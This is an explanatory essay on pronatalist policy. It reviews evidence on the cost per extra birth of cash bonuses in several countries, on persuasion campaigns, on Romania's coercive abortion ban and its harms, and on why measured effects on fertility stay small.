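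To estimate the long-run effect, Sorvachev and Yakovlev used the regional supplements that most of Russia introduced around 2012. These ranged from nothing to more than the federal payment, and most went only to third and later children. This let them compare regions that paid more with regions that paid less, and large families with small ones in the same region. They estimate a long-run rise in fertility of more than 20 per cent. Yakovlev and Sorvachev (2025), in *Long-Run Fertility and General Equilibrium Effects of a Universal Child Voucher Program*, extended the study to fifteen years and found that a large group of Russian women had already finished having children and had more than they otherwise would have had.

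The long-run estimate requires more assumptions than the estimate of the July 2007 jump, in particular that the early effects persisted. It is still one of the largest in the literature. The form of the payment may help to explain the size of the effect, since 88 per cent of families spent the money on housing. Births rose most where homes were scarce and where the payment bought more floor space.

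### South Korea's local bonuses

South Korea's national figures hide large differences between districts. Local governments began paying their own baby bonuses in 2001, and some paid far more than others, according to VoxChina's *Lessons from the Baby Bonus in South Korea*. *Baby Bonus, Fertility, and Missing Women* (Kim, 2023) uses these differences along with complete records of births, deaths and moves. The records of moves help show whether parents registered in a generous district to have their baby there, which would raise births in that district and lower them in the one they left.

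Kim found that without the bonuses, the fertility rate in 2015 would have been 4.7 per cent, or about 0.06 children per woman, lower. The payments therefore had an effect even though the country's birth rate kept falling, and researchers could detect the effect only by comparing districts. Kim also found, unexpectedly, that the bonuses raised the number of girls born as third or later children, which had been unnaturally low.

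### What an extra birth costs

A government cannot pay only the parents who would otherwise not have had a child, because it does not know who they are. Suppose there would have been 100 births without the policy, and that the policy raises births by a proportion *e*. The state then pays a sum *B* for each of 100 × (1 + *e*) births, but only 100 × *e* of them are extra. Dividing one by the other gives

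cost per extra birth = *B* (1 + *e*) / *e*

In Quebec the average payment was about C$1,900 and births rose by 14.5 per cent. Of every 114.5 payments, 100 went to births that would have happened anyway, so each extra birth cost C$1,900 × 1.145 / 0.145, or about C$15,000.

| Programme | Rise in births | Cost per extra birth |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, from 1988 | 14.5% over eight years | C$15,000 |
| Spain, from 2007 | 3% on introduction | €86,000 |
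| Spain, from 2011 | 6% fall on cancellation | €45,000 |
| Russia, from 2007 | 10% at first, over 20% later | $50,000 |
| South Korea, up to 2015 | About 5% | 21 times the average bonus |

The figures for Quebec and Russia are the researchers' own, and the others come from the formula. When *e* is small, halving it roughly doubles the estimated cost. The two Spanish rows use the same €2,500 payment, but the cost is nearly twice as high with one response as with the other.

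A more general estimate comes from Stone (2025), *Expand the Child Tax Credit*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, an American organisation that promotes marriage and larger families. Stone reviewed 43 studies of cash payments and found that a benefit worth 4 per cent of GDP per head is associated with about 1 per cent more births. With *B* at 0.04 and *e* at 0.01, the formula gives 0.04 × 1.01 / 0.01, or about four times GDP per head, for each extra child. In the United States that is close to $350,000, and 99 per cent of the spending goes to births that would have happened anyway.

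The 4 per cent is the total value of everything a family will receive over a whole childhood, not a yearly payment. Stone discounts the later years, because money in ten years' time is worth less to a parent than money now. By this method, an allowance of $1,000 a year for 18 years is worth about $13,000, or 15 per cent of American GDP per head, and Stone expects it to raise births by 2 to 5 per cent. A payment of 4 per cent of GDP per head every year would be worth about half of GDP per head, and the rule would predict around 13 per cent more births.

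The estimates behind the average differ a good deal, even for the same policy in the same country. Stone lists six studies of Australia's 2004 baby bonus, which was worth about 7 per cent of GDP per head. Their estimates of its effect on births are 1, 2, 2, 5, 7 and 12 per cent. The lowest implies a cost of seven times GDP per head for each extra birth, and the highest implies about two-thirds of GDP per head.

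The deadweight money was not necessarily wasted, since Milligan points out that it may have helped poor families with the costs of another child. A government that would have paid child benefit anyway can treat the extra births as a bonus. The formula matters when births are the main reason for the spending.

### Earlier births and additional births

The economist Leonard Lopoo, whose Wall Street Journal article prompted Stone's reply, thinks baby bonuses only persuade couples to have a child sooner. A short calculation shows how large a temporary rise in the yearly birth rate such a bonus can produce.

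Suppose that women always end up with 1.5 children on average, but that the average age at which they give birth falls by 0.1 years every year. After ten years women are having their children a whole year younger than before, so those ten calendar years contain eleven years' worth of births. The yearly rate is 1.5 × 1.1, or 1.65. Demographers write this as

yearly rate = completed fertility × (1 − *r*)

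where *r* is the yearly change in the average age at birth, here −0.1. If the average age were rising by 0.1 a year instead, the rate would be 1.35. The rise to 1.65 is a gain of 10 per cent, more than the whole effect Kim found in South Korea, and it contains no additional children. It also ends as soon as the average age stops falling. The rate then drops back to 1.5, and a government that took credit for the rise will have to explain the fall.

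Quebec's two baby bonuses seem to have differed in how long their effects lasted. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility*, a 2024 handbook chapter by Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, describes a study of the first, introduced in the 1970s. It raised births over five years about as much as the later bonus did, but had no effect after fifteen. *Baby Bonus, anyone?*, by Malak, Rahman and Yip, used completed fertility to study the 1988 bonus and found both a temporary effect and a permanent one, which Stone summarises as 9 per cent in the short run and 2 per cent in the long run. At 2 per cent, the formula puts the cost of each additional child in Quebec at about C$97,000 rather than C$15,000.

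Stone accepts that the effect on completed family size is only about a third as large as the short-run effect, but does not regard earlier births as a failure. In a 2024 survey by the institute, 22 per cent of American women of childbearing age wanted a child within two years, but birth data suggest that only about 10 per cent will have one. Helping them start sooner gives them something they want. It also brings generations closer together, so more people are alive at once. These are good arguments for the policy, though a country that stays at 1.5 children per woman will still shrink.

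Stone's best evidence for a lasting effect comes from Czechia and Slovakia, which had the same family policy when they separated in 1993. Slovakia then cut its benefits further and for longer, while Czechia expanded its own from 2005. Among women who turned 30 between 1980 and 1993, Slovaks had 0.17 more children than Czechs, but among those who turned 30 in 2013, Czechs had 0.14 more. Stone counts children born by the time women were 40, so changes in when women had children cannot explain much of this reversal. But the comparison covers only two countries, and their economies also developed differently after the split.

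Hungary's case is less settled than Stone suggests. A fertility measure designed to remove the effect of changes in the timing of births rose there between 2014 and 2023, while it fell in almost every other rich country. Stone wrote in May 2025 that Hungary's policies had conclusively worked. The ordinary fertility rate has since returned to roughly its 2010 level. If Stone is right, Hungarian women now in their twenties and thirties will end up having more children than that rate implies, but it will take another decade or more to find out.

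### Why the reviews disagree

Several groups of researchers have described much the same evidence quite differently. In *Family Policies in Low Fertility Countries*, a review in Population and Development Review, Gauthier and Gietel-Basten (2025) find that family policies have a modest direct impact on fertility. The two demographers treat family policy as part of the welfare state and stress that many of these measures were meant to promote equality rather than births. Stone, who directs the Institute for Family Studies' Pronatalism Initiative, wrote to persuade Congress to expand a tax credit.

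Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Stone estimates that a $1,000 yearly allowance in the United States would raise fertility by about 0.05 children per woman, which most demographers would also call modest. But Stone calculates that a lasting gain of 0.05 to 0.15 would mean 10 to 30 million more Americans by 2100, because the extra children would later have children of their own.

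Researchers disagree about which policies work best. Hart and colleagues, most of whom work in Norwegian public research, find the firmest evidence for childcare. As Norway expanded its nurseries, each additional percentage point of coverage raised the number of children women had by the age of 35 by about 0.7 per cent. Coverage rose from nothing to 60 per cent over several decades, which implies a 44 per cent increase in the number of children women had by that age. They also find that long paid leave raises births, as do cash payments in many countries, and there is growing evidence that some of the effects of cash last. Reserving part of the leave for fathers had no measurable effect in the Nordic countries and seems to have reduced births by about 5 per cent in Spain.

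By contrast, a review by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, summarised by AEI, finds modest effects from income and housing support and small ones from leave and childcare. Oster is closer to Hart, and considers the evidence strongest for childcare, maternity leave and fertility treatment and inconclusive for payments at birth. Stone did not compare cash with childcare, because the 43 studies cover only direct payments.

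Part of the explanation may be that the Norwegian result comes from a time when mothers had few alternatives. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on childcare and leave comes from places where having a child was especially damaging to a woman's career, such as Norway in the 1970s and central Europe in the 2000s. Countries where most small children already have a nursery place cannot repeat an expansion that started from zero.

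The published studies may also be unrepresentative. Hart and colleagues report signs that researchers and journals favour results that show an effect, and that researchers test many subgroups and emphasise those that show one. Both practices would make policy look more effective than it is. Other studies probably understate the effect. Several studies of parental leave compare mothers who gave birth just before a reform with those who gave birth just after it. If both groups will be entitled to the new leave for their next child, the comparison misses most of the reform's incentive to have one.

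Stone looked at whole countries to try to avoid relying on small, unusual studies. In 17 countries that expanded their cash benefits between 2003 and 2018, spending on families rose by about 0.7 per cent of GDP and fertility by about 9 per cent, compared with what a statistical model predicted. The estimate depends heavily on how the model handles existing trends. When the model accounts only for permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, the estimated effect is 0.59 children per woman, which is implausibly large. When it also allows each country its own trend, the effect falls to 0.14.

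Stone then built a separate comparison for each country by blending other countries that had resembled it before the reform. Eight of the 17 countries showed a clear gain, two showed a loss and seven were unclear. South Korea was one of the two that showed a loss, although Kim's comparison of its districts shows a gain. Among the 12 countries where the blend was a good match, five showed a gain, two showed a loss and five were unclear. These results are some evidence that cash raises births, but they do not suggest that a government can count on a gain.

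The 9 per cent rise in births is much larger than the 1 per cent in Stone's rule, but the spending was also much larger. In a country with 10 births a year for every 1,000 people, 0.7 per cent of GDP is seven times GDP per head for every 1,000 people. A 9 per cent rise adds 0.9 births, so each extra birth costs nearly eight times GDP per head, about twice what the rule implies. Part of the difference arises because this calculation does not discount later payments.

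### From 1.3 children to 2.1

By simple extrapolation from these estimates, replacement-level fertility would cost a little over 3 per cent of GDP a year. That looks affordable, since France already spends roughly as much on family subsidies. Going from 1.3 children per woman to 2.1 is a rise of 62 per cent. At 4 per cent of GDP per head for each 1 per cent more births, the benefit would have to be worth about two and a half times GDP per head for every child. If there are 8 births a year for every 1,000 people at a rate of 1.3, the benefit would go to about 13 at a rate of 2.1.

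There are good reasons not to believe this calculation. No government has tried a payment of that size. The largest in Stone's list is the monthly payment Poland introduced in 2016, worth about 1.6 times GDP per head over a childhood. The rule predicts 40 per cent more births from it, but the study Stone cites found 27 per cent. Poland's fertility rate is now lower than before the payment began.

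The first couples to respond to a payment are also likely to be those who had nearly decided to have a child anyway. The remaining couples need more persuading, so extrapolating in a straight line from the effects of small payments will underestimate how much money a larger rise in births requires. In *Childbearing and the Distribution of the Reservation Price of Fertility*, Choo and Jales (2021) estimated the smallest payment that would persuade each woman to have another child under South Korea's bonus programme. They concluded that the programme would have to be about 15 times larger to bring fertility back to the level the country wanted.

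Results from one place may not hold in another. Nisticò, an economist at the University of Naples Federico II, studied the minimum income that Italy introduced in 2019 by comparing people just above and just below the eligibility threshold. Over two years, the money made recipients in the South 18 per cent more likely to have a child, but it had no effect in the centre and north.

A payment on this scale would also affect the rest of the economy. Maternity capital pushed up house prices in Russia, which made it harder for young people without a second child to afford a home. Many of the people taxed to fund the payment would also be of an age to have children. If the lasting effect were only a third as large as the rule implies, the cost would rise from about 3 per cent of GDP to nearly 10.

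Stone does not think that money alone could bring the United States back to a fertility rate of 2.1. That would take a credit of $7,000 to $9,000 per child, costing perhaps $550 billion to $800 billion a year more than the country spends now, and Stone calls that "not feasible". AEI cites an estimate that raising the rate by 0.2 children per woman would cost $250 billion a year. Stone argues that spending is still worthwhile because a rate of 1.65 rather than 1.5 in 2030 would mean tens of millions more people by 2100.

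## Can governments persuade or pressure people into having children?

Payments make children cheaper but don't change how many children people want. A government could instead try to persuade people to want more children, or take away their access to contraception and abortion. Either would cost it much less than a benefit worth two and a half years' income per child.

### Campaigns by ministries

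Singapore has tried to persuade people to have fewer children and, at other times, to have more. In 1972 it launched "Stop at Two", with posters saying that two children were enough, whether girls or boys. It also charged higher hospital fees for later births and gave those children lower priority in school admissions. Fertility fell below replacement level within five years. But it had already dropped from 4.7 children per woman in 1965 to about 3.0 when the campaign began, so the campaign can explain only part of the fall.

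In March 1987 Singapore's government changed its advice to "Have Three or More, if you can afford it" and added tax rebates. The next year births rose by about a fifth, and the fertility rate went from 1.6 to nearly 2.0. But 1988 was also a Year of the Dragon, which is considered lucky. The rate fell in 1989 and was back at 1.6 by 2000. Nobody has managed to separate the effects of the slogan, the rebates and the Dragon year.

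Italy's health ministry announced a national Fertility Day for 22 September 2016. One of its posters showed a young woman holding an hourglass, with the message that beauty has no age limit but fertility does. Another called fertility a common good. Many Italians found the campaign insulting to people who could not conceive or could not afford children, at a time when more than a third of young people looking for work were unemployed. Matteo Renzi, then prime minister, remarked that none of his friends had had a child because of a poster. The ministry withdrew the images, and then had to withdraw a replacement brochure that used a photo of a group including a black man to illustrate bad company. Births fell from 486,000 in 2015 to 458,000 in 2017. Nobody has estimated the campaign's effect, but it did not stop the decline.

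China's government, which used to limit births, now promotes them. Since 2022 it has run pilot projects in dozens of cities to build a "new-era" culture of marriage and childbearing, including by discouraging high bride prices. Local officials have phoned newly married women to ask when they plan to get pregnant, and in 2024 a state-run newspaper urged universities to teach courses on love and marriage. In January 2026 the government also began charging value-added tax on condoms and other contraceptives, though the tax is too small to change many decisions. No study has isolated the effect of any of these measures, and births still fell sharply in 2025.

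Russia's 2024 ban on promoting childlessness restricts speech in films, advertising and social media, with fines of up to 400,000 roubles for individuals and 5 million for companies. Nobody has measured its effect, and doing so will be difficult because the statistics agency stopped publishing monthly birth figures in 2025.

The lack of a measured effect does not rule out a small one, because a national campaign reaches everyone at once and leaves researchers no group to compare with. A large effect would be hard to miss, and none of these four countries has had a lasting rise in births that would suggest one.

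### The Georgian patriarch's offer

Some messages seem to have changed birth rates. The best-known example comes from Georgia, a country of 3.7 million people. In late 2007 Ilia II, the patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, promised to baptise and become godfather to every third or later child of a married Orthodox couple. He baptised almost 5,000 infants by the end of 2008.

Births rose sharply that year. Stone, who also reviewed the studies of cash payments, wrote the main study of the episode with Seung-Hun Chung and two other economists, and *Fertility Trends in Georgia* (Keshelava and Surguladze, 2026) summarises it. Chung and colleagues compared Georgia with a blend of other countries and concluded that the offer raised fertility by about 0.3 children per woman, or 17 to 20 per cent. By Stone's rule for cash, a government would need to pay about two-thirds of a year's GDP per head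 for every child to get the same result. Chung and colleagues also found in survey data that the yearly chance of a third birth rose by about 80 per cent among married Orthodox women relative to women whom the offer did not cover. The estimated total is 30,000 to 40,000 extra births between 2008 and 2013.

Stone's earlier article for the Institute for Family Studies, *In Georgia, a Religiously-Inspired Baby Boom?*, reports that third births nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010. The whole rise took place within marriage, while births outside marriage fell. The offer should have produced this pattern, but couples who married in order to qualify would have produced some of it without having any extra children.

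The rise in births may have had other causes. The economy had grown by about 10 per cent a year in 2006 and 2007, and the head of the civil registry credited the boom. Birth registration also improved around the same time. Geostat's *Vital Statistics Report in Georgia 2024* (2025), from the national statistics office, explains that newborns began to receive personal identification numbers in 2008, and that a child without one cannot start kindergarten or school. Statisticians had been adding births from hospital records since 2003, so better registration probably explains only a small part of the rise. Couples may also have hurried to have a third child while the patriarch, who was 74 when he made the offer, was still alive.

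The number of baptisms is another reason for caution. In nearly ten years, the patriarch baptised just over 30,000 children, about a third of all third and later births in that period. The estimated number of extra births in the first six years alone is at least as large. Either the offer influenced many couples who never took it up, perhaps including some who had a first or second child sooner so as to reach a third, or something else was also raising births.

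*Does Religious Activity Affect Childbearing Decisions?* (Lanchava, 2014) found no effect. It used a household survey to compare Orthodox families with others, mostly Armenians and Azerbaijanis, from 2000 to 2010. After the offer, third births became slightly less common among the Orthodox relative to the others. But the sample included only 258 non-Orthodox mothers with two or more children, and the margin of error is wide enough to allow a rise of up to about a third. The two groups' birth rates had also begun to diverge between 2004 and 2006, before the offer, which undermines the comparison. Lanchava's statistical correction for this assumes that the earlier trends would have continued unchanged. The larger study is more convincing, so the patriarch probably raised births, though perhaps by less than 17 per cent.

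According to Geostat, the fertility rate rose from 2.00 in 2010 to 2.31 in 2015, then fell to 1.67 in 2024. Geostat's *Summary of Vital Statistics* (2026) lists 37,867 births for 2025, more than a third fewer than in 2015. The baptisms continued throughout this decline. Ilia II had about 50,000 godchildren when he died in March 2026, and his successor, Shio III, has already taken on more than 1,400, according to *Massentaufen in Georgien* (2026).

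Most of the fall in births has been in first and second children. Third and later children made up 18 per cent of births in 2014 and 30 per cent in 2024. An honour reserved for parents who have a third child does little to influence people who are marrying at 30 instead of 23 or not starting a family at all.

Lanchava cites a survey in which about 94 per cent of Georgians considered the patriarch the most trusted man in the country, a level of trust few health ministers have. He also offered parents a personal tie between their child and the head of their church, which they valued and could not get elsewhere. The offer matched what people already wanted, since Keshelava and Surguladze report that about half of Georgians consistently named three children as the ideal. Italy's ministry had no comparable standing and only reminded its audience that time was running out.

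### Soap operas and a papal visit

Television can change family size without urging people to have more or fewer children. Brazil's fertility rate fell from about 6 children per woman in 1960 to below 3 by the early 1990s, although the government ran no campaign for smaller families. During those decades the Globo network spread across the country, and tens of millions of people watched its soap operas every evening. Most of the leading female characters had no children, and most of the rest had only one.

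Globo reached different areas in different years, so researchers could compare areas with and without it. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found significantly lower fertility among women in areas that already had it. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 8 per cent at ages 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent at ages 35 to 44, with no clear effect on younger women. Women were therefore mostly stopping having children sooner rather than starting later. The effect was strongest among poorer women.

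La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that Globo had expanded first into places where births were already about to fall. They also found that parents in areas that received Globo's signal named their children after soap opera characters, so the programmes themselves mattered, not only the presence of a television. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found that fertility also fell in rural Indian villages after cable television arrived.

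Brazil also provides a rare test of a message in the other direction. Pope John Paul II spoke against contraception on a visit in October 1991, while a national health survey was under way. The economists Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul compared women interviewed before and after the visit, and found that the share who intended to use contraception fell by more than 40 per cent. Births nine months later rose by only about 1.6 per cent, so the visit changed women's stated intentions far more than their behaviour.

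The soap operas had a larger effect, probably because people watched them for years without being asked for anything. No comparable study shows that television has raised births. A government could pay for dramas about happy large families, but viewers would have to choose to watch them, and many of the other programs they watched would show other kinds of families.

### The same benefit, different upbringings

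In 1982 the Soviet government gave mothers in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania 35 roubles a month until a child's first birthday, about a quarter of the average woman's wage. It also added a payment at birth and 18 months of job protection. Brainerd and Malkova (2025), in *How Religion Mediates the Fertility Response to Maternity Benefits*, compared women there with women in five other socialist countries where benefits did not change, including Hungary and Bulgaria. Before the reform, 12 in every 100 Baltic women aged 18 to 33 had a child each year. Afterwards the figure rose by 2.9, an increase of 24 per cent.

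The data came from a later survey that also asked how important religion had been in each woman's childhood home. Births rose by 46 per cent among the 31 per cent of Baltic women who said it had been very or somewhat important, while the estimated change among the others was almost zero.

In most countries religious and secular women differ in so many ways that a comparison like this would mean little. Soviet rule had made them unusually alike in the Baltics. The state closed churches and banned religious teaching for children, so faith survived mainly inside families. By adulthood the two groups had similar schooling, jobs, ages at marriage and birth rates. Brainerd and Malkova think that women from religious homes had learned to prefer larger families but could not afford them until they received the benefit. Women without that preference took the money and had no more children than before.

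The results are less precise than they look. The rise of 5.7 births per 100 among religious women, who made up 31 per cent of the women, accounts for only about 1.8 of the overall rise of 2.9. Either secular women also responded a little, or the estimate for religious women is too low. The gap between religious and secular women is statistically clear only in Lithuania, which is mostly Catholic and where 64 per cent of the women had religious upbringings. Some of the extra first births came from women having children a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Second births rose without coming earlier, which suggests that some families ended up larger.

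If this interpretation is right, money and norms work together to raise births, and a government needs both. But a government cannot give adults a religious upbringing they did not have, and the Soviet state had spent four decades trying to prevent such upbringings. Brainerd and Malkova expect payments to produce fewer additional births as religious belief declines.

### Romania's abortion ban

Reason's *Storks Don't Take Orders From the State* makes the common libertarian argument that efforts to control a nation's birth rate inevitably end in control over women. This is too strong, since France and Sweden have supported families for generations without such control. But the largest rise in births that any peacetime government has brought about did come from coercion.

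In the mid-1960s Romanian women had about four abortions for every birth, because abortion was legal and cheap and modern contraceptives were scarce. In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned abortion without warning for most women under 45 who had fewer than four children, and stopped importing contraceptives. Births rose from 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman.

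Women then got round the ban by buying smuggled pills, bribing doctors and going to illegal abortionists. The fertility rate fell to 2.9 by 1970 and about 2.0 by 1983, almost where it had started. The government responded by raising the tax on childless adults and making women have gynaecological examinations at work, to detect pregnancies early so that women could not end them in secret. This raised the rate only to about 2.4. After the regime fell in December 1989, the new government legalised abortion within days, and by 1991 the rate was about 1.6.

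The ban led women to have more children, as well as to have them earlier. The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches estimated that women who spent most of their childbearing years under it had about half a child, or 25 per cent, more than they otherwise would have. The increase was larger among less educated women, who had fewer ways of avoiding a birth. Researchers do not agree that any cash programme has had a lasting effect of that size.

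The ban harmed women and their children. Official records attribute more than 9,000 deaths to illegal abortions under the ban, and the true number was probably higher. By 1989 about 170 women died for every 100,000 births, the highest rate in Europe. The rate halved in the first year after legalisation. When the regime fell, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions, many of them left there by parents who were still alive. The institutions remained long after Ceaușescu was gone. Starting in 2000, American researchers randomly chose half of a group of 136 young children from Bucharest orphanages for foster care. At four and a half, the children chosen for foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for children who had always lived with their families.

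A democracy with open borders could probably not repeat even the initial rise in births that followed Romania's abortion ban. Poland's near-total ban took effect in January 2021, and legal abortions fell from about 1,100 in 2019 to just over 100 in 2021. But Polish women have contraception, can order abortion pills by post and can travel to Germany or Czechia. Births still fell, from 355,000 in 2020 to about 252,000 in 2024. Romania's ban had a large effect because the state could block nearly every alternative, and it began to fail as soon as people found new ones.

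In 1994, at a UN conference in Cairo, 179 governments accepted that couples and individuals have the right to decide freely how many children to have and when. That right rules out Romania's methods, whatever their effect on births. It allows persuasion like the Georgian patriarch's, because couples who ignored him lost nothing they already had. Telephone calls from officials about a woman's pregnancy plans are harder to judge by this standard, because she is free to say no but has to say it to someone with power over her.

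## Why are the effects of pronatalist policy small?

No government has brought a country from very low fertility back to replacement level without coercion, and most measured effects of payments are a few per cent. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. All of them could be partly true, but they have different implications for whether spending five times as much would work.

### Payments are small beside the cost of a child

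A payment is likely to change a couple's decision only if it is large compared with what the child will cost them. China pays 300 yuan a month for each child under three, according to Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026), which comes to 10,800 yuan over three years. The YuWa Population Research Institute, a private Chinese think tank, puts the average cost of raising a child to 18 at 580,000 yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s Child-Rearing Bill Is Steep but Extra Children Cost Less, Report Says* (2026). The subsidy therefore covers

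10,800 / 580,000 = 0.019, or about 2 per cent of the cost.

YuWa reaches its figure by dividing a family's living expenses among its members, so the figure includes part of the cost of a home the parents would have needed anyway. The institute also estimates that having a child raises a family's spending by 253,000 yuan. The subsidy covers about 4 per cent of that increase. The subsidy is worth about 11 per cent of China's GDP per head, so by Stone's rule for cash payments, it should raise births by just under 3 per cent. A gain of that size would be hard to see in a country where births fell by a sixth in 2025.

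YuWa wants the state to pay 1,000 yuan a month for a first child, 2,000 for a second and 3,000 for each further child, until the child turns 18. For a first child that adds up to 216,000 yuan, or 37 per cent of the average cost of raising a child. For a third it is 648,000 yuan, more than the average cost. Norway's Birth Rate Committee's *Policy for new generations* (2026) rejects payments that large on the principle that people should have children mainly because they want them.

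Expense is only one reason people don't have more children. In a 2017 Chinese national survey, 77 per cent of the women who did not plan another child gave the expense as a reason, and a third said that nobody could look after the child (Liang, Huang and He 2024, *中国生育成本报告 2024 版*). Norway spends more on families than most rich countries, but many parents there still say they lack the energy for another child. Both parents now usually work, and they spend more active time with their children than earlier generations did.

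One objection is that high costs can explain the fall in births only if children have become more expensive. *The Child Cost Index* (Patterson and Sarsons 2026) compared the price of a fixed bundle of goods and services for a child in the United States with the price of what childless couples buy, from 1990 to 2023. Both prices more than doubled, but their ratio hardly changed. Childcare and school fees rose much faster than other prices, but rising housing costs offset this because housing is a larger share of adults' budgets than of the extra spending a child requires. Mothers' lost earnings also fell from about 35 per cent of the total cost of a child to about 17 per cent.

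Free time is the only thing parents now give up noticeably more of to raise a child. American parents spend more hours on childcare than they did in 1990, and most of the extra hours come out of their leisure. How much this adds to the cost of a child depends on what an hour of leisure is worth, which nobody can observe directly.

American fertility fell from 2.12 children per woman in 2007 to 1.63 in 2024, and a rise in the price of children is unlikely to be the main cause. This somewhat weakens the case for payments, but lowering the price could still bring more births, because a price can be too high without having risen.

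### Subsidies reach couples, and fewer people form couples

A baby bonus gives someone without a partner little incentive to have a child. Fewer than 5 per cent of births in South Korea take place outside marriage, according to N-IUSSP's *Not just later*. Korean women now first marry at around 31, up from 25 a generation ago, and fewer marry at all.

Demographers split a fall in fertility into the part due to fewer marriages and the part due to smaller families among married couples. Suppose that 80 per cent of women marry and have two children each, while unmarried women have none. Fertility is 1.6 children per woman. A generation later, 60 per cent of women marry and have 1.9 children each, so fertility is 1.14. The fall in marriage accounts for 0.39 of the drop (0.2 times the average of 2.0 and 1.9), and smaller families account for the other 0.07 (0.1 times the average of 0.8 and 0.6).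 If a government paid married couples enough that they went back to having two children each, it would recover less than a sixth of the drop.

*The increasing importance of changes in nuptiality* finds, using UN data, that smaller families within marriage drove the early fall in births in low-fertility Asian societies, but fewer and later marriages have driven most of the recent decline. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore nevertheless aimed much of their support at married couples who might have another child. *Fewer Couples, Fewer Births* (Chiocchio and Garstenauer, 2026) finds that declines in marriage and cohabitation also lowered fertility between 2005 and 2020 in the United States and every EU country it studied, even those where fertility rose overall. *Yes, Marriage Still Matters for Fertility* attributes 75 per cent of the US fertility decline since 2007 to falling marriage,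 though the Institute for Family Studies, which produced it, exists partly to promote marriage.

The decline in partnership explains less of the fall in births in the Nordic countries. Andersson reports in *What policy can do about falling fertility* that a decline in cohabitation cannot account for Sweden's falling birth rate. Couples who live together have become less likely to have a first child, while parents are about as likely as before to have a second or third. For Finland, Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2022) simulated in *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?* how first births would have changed if only how often couples formed and separated had changed. This explained part of the decline, but according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2022), the main cause was couples postponing children or not having them.

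The calculation also doesn't establish causes. Where nearly all births follow a wedding, many people marry because they want a child. If fewer people want children, fewer will marry, and the calculation will attribute the fall in births to marriage. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, points to a cause that could affect both marriage and childbearing. Women gain more than men from giving up traditional roles at home, so a woman with a career who doubts that a man will do his share may delay having children until it is too late, or never have them.

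### Younger generations give parenthood a lower priority

Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, argue that parenthood has become less important to adults relative to their other goals, a change they call "shifting priorities". Careers have become central to many people's identity. Travel and entertainment are easier to get, and friends and employers no longer expect everyone to have children. Parents are also under pressure to put more time and money into each child. Kearney and Levine think the change is strengthened because people copy those around them, and they cite a study in which workers whose colleagues had fewer children went on to have fewer themselves.

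Each recent generation of American women has had fewer children by a given age than the one before, and the gap keeps widening. This pattern suggests that young women are starting adult life with different plans, since a recession or a jump in rents would affect women of all ages in the same few years. In a 2023 American survey, 71 per cent of adults said that a career they enjoy is very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, and 61 per cent said the same of close friends, but only 26 per cent said so of having children.

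People's stated wishes about having children have changed quickly in some countries. *What's needed to encourage larger families?* (Lokshin, 2025) reports that 4 per cent of Finnish men born in 1975–79 did not want children when they were 25, compared with 25 per cent of men born a decade later. For women, the share rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Differences in income do not explain the change. *Fewer young women want children* (Kjønnsforskning.no, 2025) reports that more young women in Norway said they wanted no children in 2022 than in 2019, while the share of young men did not change, but two surveys three years apart are weak evidence of a trend.

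If Kearney and Levine are right, most subsidies arrive too late. A woman who hears of a new payment at 33 has already chosen a career, a city and perhaps a partner with certain expectations. A lottery for housing credit in Brazil offers some support, because people who won in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won only in their thirties.

The difficulty with this explanation is that it is hard to tell whether people want fewer children or face obstacles to having them. Norway's committee found that most young people still expect to have children and would like to start earlier than people now do. It also found that more people end up with fewer children than they wanted. The OECD thinks that young Koreans' choices are constrained by working practices and gender norms from a time when men earned the money and women stayed at home. A woman who puts her career first because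 her employer punishes mothers may still want children.

The American evidence on leisure is ambiguous in the same way. As evenings without children become more enjoyable, parents give up more, and one could describe that as either a greater sacrifice or a change in priorities. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, a 2025 paper by Kearney and Levine, allows for both descriptions by attributing the shift to a mixture of norms, economic conditions and wider social forces. That makes the explanation hard to refute and gives a minister little idea of what to change.

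### Low birth rates may feed themselves

In 2006 the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed that a country whose fertility stays very low for long enough may be unable to recover. They called this the low-fertility trap and described three feedback loops that could produce it.

- The demographic loop is population momentum, by which small generations leave fewer potential mothers.
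- In the social loop, children who grow up among small families come to see them as normal. They want fewer children themselves, and usually have fewer still.
- In the economic loop, an ageing population slows growth and raises the cost of pensions. Young people then expect to earn less than they need for the standard of living they grew up with, so they delay or give up having children to keep it.

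The demographic loop reduces the number of births but not the number per woman, so it can shrink a population without trapping its fertility rate. Only the other two loops, or something similar, could trap the rate. Services for families may form another loop. Kearney and Pardue (2026), in *Demographic Headwinds*, summarise research by Jeffrey Clemens on American school districts. A 10 per cent fall in enrolment raised the cost per pupil by four times as much as a 10 per cent rise lowered it. A place that loses children must therefore pay more for each one who remains or provide less, which would make it a worse place to raise a family.

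A feedback loop can amplify a policy's effect without creating a trap. Suppose half of any change in one generation's fertility carries over to the next through changed expectations. If a policy raises the fertility rate by 0.1, the next generation gains a further 0.05, the one after that 0.025, and so on. The total gain approaches 0.2, twice the policy's initial effect.

A fertility trap requires a tipping point. Suppose it is 1.5 children per woman, so that generations raised when the rate is higher drift towards 1.9 and those raised when it is lower drift towards 1.1. A programme that raises the rate from 1.2 to 1.4 would then have no lasting effect, because the rate would fall again in the next generation. A programme that raises it to 1.6 could end after a generation, because changed expectations would keep moving the rate towards 1.9.

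Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, puts the threshold for a fertility trap at 1.5 children per woman and argues that no country that fell below it has recovered and stayed above it for long. This is weaker evidence for a trap than it seems, because something that lowers fertility everywhere would also push recovered countries back down, whether or not a trap exists. Finland's rate was close to 1.9 in 2010, well above any such threshold, and has since dropped to about 1.25.

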